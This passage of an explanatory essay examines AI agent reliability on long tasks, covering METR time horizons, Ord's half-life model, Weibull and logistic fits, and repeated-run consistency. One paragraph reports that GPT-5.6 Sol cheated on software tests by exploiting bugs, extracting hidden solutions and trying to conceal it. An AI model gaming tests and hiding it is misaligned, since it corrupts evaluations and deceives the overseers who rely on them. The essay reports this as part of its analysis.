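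The harm a failure does also depends on whether anyone notices it and can undo it. If users notice every failure and can undo it without loss, they can try again, and the amplified policy needs about 1.1 attempts per success. If they catch 90% of both policies' failures, the break-even level of harm rises tenfold, from 41 to about 410. But a large result is probably harder to check than a small one. If users catch 90% of the weak policy's failures but half of the amplified policy's, the break-even level rises only to about 75.

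### Longer tasks and newer systems

Claims that AI is becoming more or less reliable often confuse comparing one system on shorter and longer tasks with comparing an older and a newer system on the same tasks. The formula for naive amplification implies falling reliability only in the first comparison, because it describes calling the same model many times. A newer model may have a lower ε, the chance of failure per decision.

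A model can become more capable while its users see it fail more often. Suppose a new model cuts the chance of error per step from 1% to 0.1%. Its success rate on ten-step tasks rises from 90.4% to 99.0%. If users respond by giving it 200-step tasks, it succeeds 81.9% of the time, which is less often than the old model did on ten-step tasks.

OpenAI's estimates for its own research work allow both comparisons. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

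| | Tasks of 2–4 hours | Tasks of 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% |

Agents did worse on the longer tasks at both dates, but they improved on both kinds of task between the two. Success would have risen from 23% to 35% even for researchers who had moved entirely from the shorter tasks to the longer ones. The figures are the company's own, though, and the tasks in October may have differed in kind from those in March.

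### Time horizons and the half-life model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measurements of how success changes with task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its method. METR measures the length of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks by timing skilled people on them, has an AI agent attempt each task several times, and fits a curve to the success rates. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is defined the same way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

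The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation for the curves. An agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If T₅₀ is its 50% horizon, it then completes a task of length t with probability

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀)

Ord called T₅₀ the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. This is the same formula as for naive amplification, with minutes in place of decisions, and Ord justifies it the same way, by assuming that failing any subtask fails the whole task.

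In this model, one horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, the best AI model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. He considered their ratio of 0.25 close enough to 0.32, given the noise.

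The model fitted people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of six-hour tasks and 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20% of the twelve-hour tasks. (Ord predicted 12.5% and 6.25%. These figures halve the success rate each time the task length doubles, but his model squares it.) He suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the average combined results from people of different ability.

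### The gap between 50% and 80%

Some later models fit the half-life model much worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | just over 1 h | about 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at most 0.25 |

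The first two rows come from METR's older suite of 170 tasks and the others from its current suite of 228. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as older models'. At a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but on METR's curve it is 27 minutes. The same constant rate would imply a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks, rather than 80%.

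The newest figures are also the least certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the 80% figure for Mythos Preview off METR's chart. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, only five of which are that long.

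GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one counts the runs in which it cheated, and METR trusts neither figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the tests, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays press reports that the update credits GPT-6 Astra with completing tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

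One explanation for a ratio below 0.32 is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is Ord's. If κ is below 1, the rate falls over time. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and people at 0.37. This finding persuaded Ord to withdraw his hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he puts the typical κ for agents at about 0.6.

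If that interpretation were right, an agent that had survived the early steps of a long chain would be fairly safe afterwards. But Ord was puzzled by Opus 4.5, because the gap between its horizons had led him to expect an unusually low κ, and Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models. A κ of 0.6 implies a ratio between the horizons of 0.15, and a ratio of 0.09 would require a κ of about 0.48. Two curves fitted to nearly the same data give different sizes for the gap, so some of it may come from the fitting.

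### How the fitting method affects the ratio

METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon directly. It fits a logistic curve with two parameters, the 50% horizon and a slope β, and the slope alone fixes the ratio:

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = (1/4)^(1/β)

Anything that flattens the curve therefore lowers the ratio. METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions that models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability unless its slope is shallow, so a few of them can flatten the whole curve. To show the effect, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

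Other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. If both extremes applied to one model, a ratio of 80% to 50% horizon of 0.09 would become 0.28, close to the half-life model's 0.32. Errors in the estimated task lengths also tend to lower 80% horizons. A mistake in METR's fitting code lowered them too, and METR corrected it in March 2026, after publishing the figures for Opus 4.5.

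The drop from 0.25 to 0.09 may be noise. Among the alternatives METR tried, the one that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave every model the same slope, and hence the same ratio. A few tasks can also matter a lot. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of those lasting two to four hours.

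The curves are least informative at the error rates that matter most for amplification. A weak policy that fails 1% of the time is operating at its 99% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that horizon is about four minutes under the half-life model but seven seconds on METR's curve, extended to 99%. Ord notes that the Weibull and logistic curves typically differ twentyfold at that level and that the data don't favour either. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

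### Different tasks or a changing failure rate

Even a perfectly measured ratio wouldn't show whether agents become less likely to fail as they go. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours, and that the failure rate within each task is constant. The 50% horizon over all tasks is then about three hours and the 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The failure rate appears to fall with length because the long tasks the agent completes are mostly the easier ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

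*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that whenever the ratio is a quarter or less, a logistic curve like METR's could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or from tasks whose failure rates rise as the agent works through them. So Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task.

Repeated runs also help show whether failure rates change during a task. If every task has a constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour version of it, so requiring two successes should halve the horizon. The horizon should shrink by less than half if failure rates rise within tasks, and by more than half if they fall. Zhao's typical estimates from METR's records imply that leading models' horizons shrink by a factor of only about 1.3 on the older suite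 and 1.4 on the newer one. This suggests that failure rates rise within tasks, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion.

The result is fragile. It assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. When Zhao used only tasks in the newer suite that people had completed under timed conditions, he could no longer rule out a constant failure rate for any of the ten leading models. A rising rate could also mean either that errors compound as a task goes on or that the difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

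A four-hour task may contain more decisions than a one-hour task, harder decisions, or both. Hamilton notes that difficulty and human time are practically the same thing in METR's data. The controlled experiments with puzzles and running sums came closer to separating length from difficulty, because they added steps while keeping the operation at each step the same. METR's tasks are more realistic, but they don't show how much of the decline comes from length alone.

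### Consistency across repeated runs

A user who relies on an agent every day needs to know whether it will succeed again at a task it has completed before. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The agents made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words.

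Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that an agent always solves scores 1, and so does a task it never solves. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. This keeps consistency separate from accuracy, but it also means that improvement can look like a loss. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it three times in five drops from 1 to 0.04. It is more capable than before, but a user who once knew not to rely on it now has to guess.

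Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. They combined consistency with two other measures, robustness to changes in the task or its tools and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, into an overall reliability score. Over the two years of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

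A stricter measure counts a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed. Two agents with the same average success rate of 80% can score differently on it. With k = 5, an agent that has an 80% chance on every task scores 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% if its runs are independent. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 80%.

Real agents lie in between. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. Suppose it solves that last group half the time. Its average success rate is then 50%, but if it tries each task five times, it succeeds every time on 34% of tasks and at least once on 66%. Zhao cites a preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successes out of four shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3. With a constant failure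 rate in every task, the factor would have been four.

This measure can make an agent seem more dependable than it would be in a chain of different tasks. If GPT-5 had to complete five different tasks of this length, drawn at random, and any failure spoiled the result, it would succeed only about 3% of the time. Repeating one task tests the same strengths and weaknesses each time, whereas a chain of different tasks is likely to include one the agent can't do.

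### Gains on fixed tasks, and self-repair

Newer models have become more reliable on tasks of a given length. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about four hours for Mythos Preview, although the two figures come from different task suites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete an hour-long task about half the time, while Mythos Preview should complete it more than 80% of the time.

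Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Adapting to mistakes matters for amplification because a bad decision need not ruin the result if the agent notices a failed test and rewrites its code.

Rabanser and colleagues observed such recovery when they made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, for instance by rejecting a login or returning an error. Most models did almost as well as without the faults. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered many models' performance more than the faults did. The tool faults came from outside the agent and, like the timeouts in Santos's tax experiment, were easy to detect, while an agent's own mistake often produces no error message.

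The evidence on unnoticed mistakes is more mixed. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than older models' did. But to decide which results to check, a user also needs the agent to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Agents have generally become better at this on τ-bench but not noticeably better on GAIA, and some of the newest models have become worse. TechRadar also reports that OpenAI's agents can hand in work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

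Success rates may also be much lower in ordinary work than on benchmarks. Naam estimates from the companies' data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. He attributes the gap to real work being messier, with success harder to define and check. METR's times also come from people new to each task, and an expert may need as little as a tenth of that time, which would explain part of the gap.
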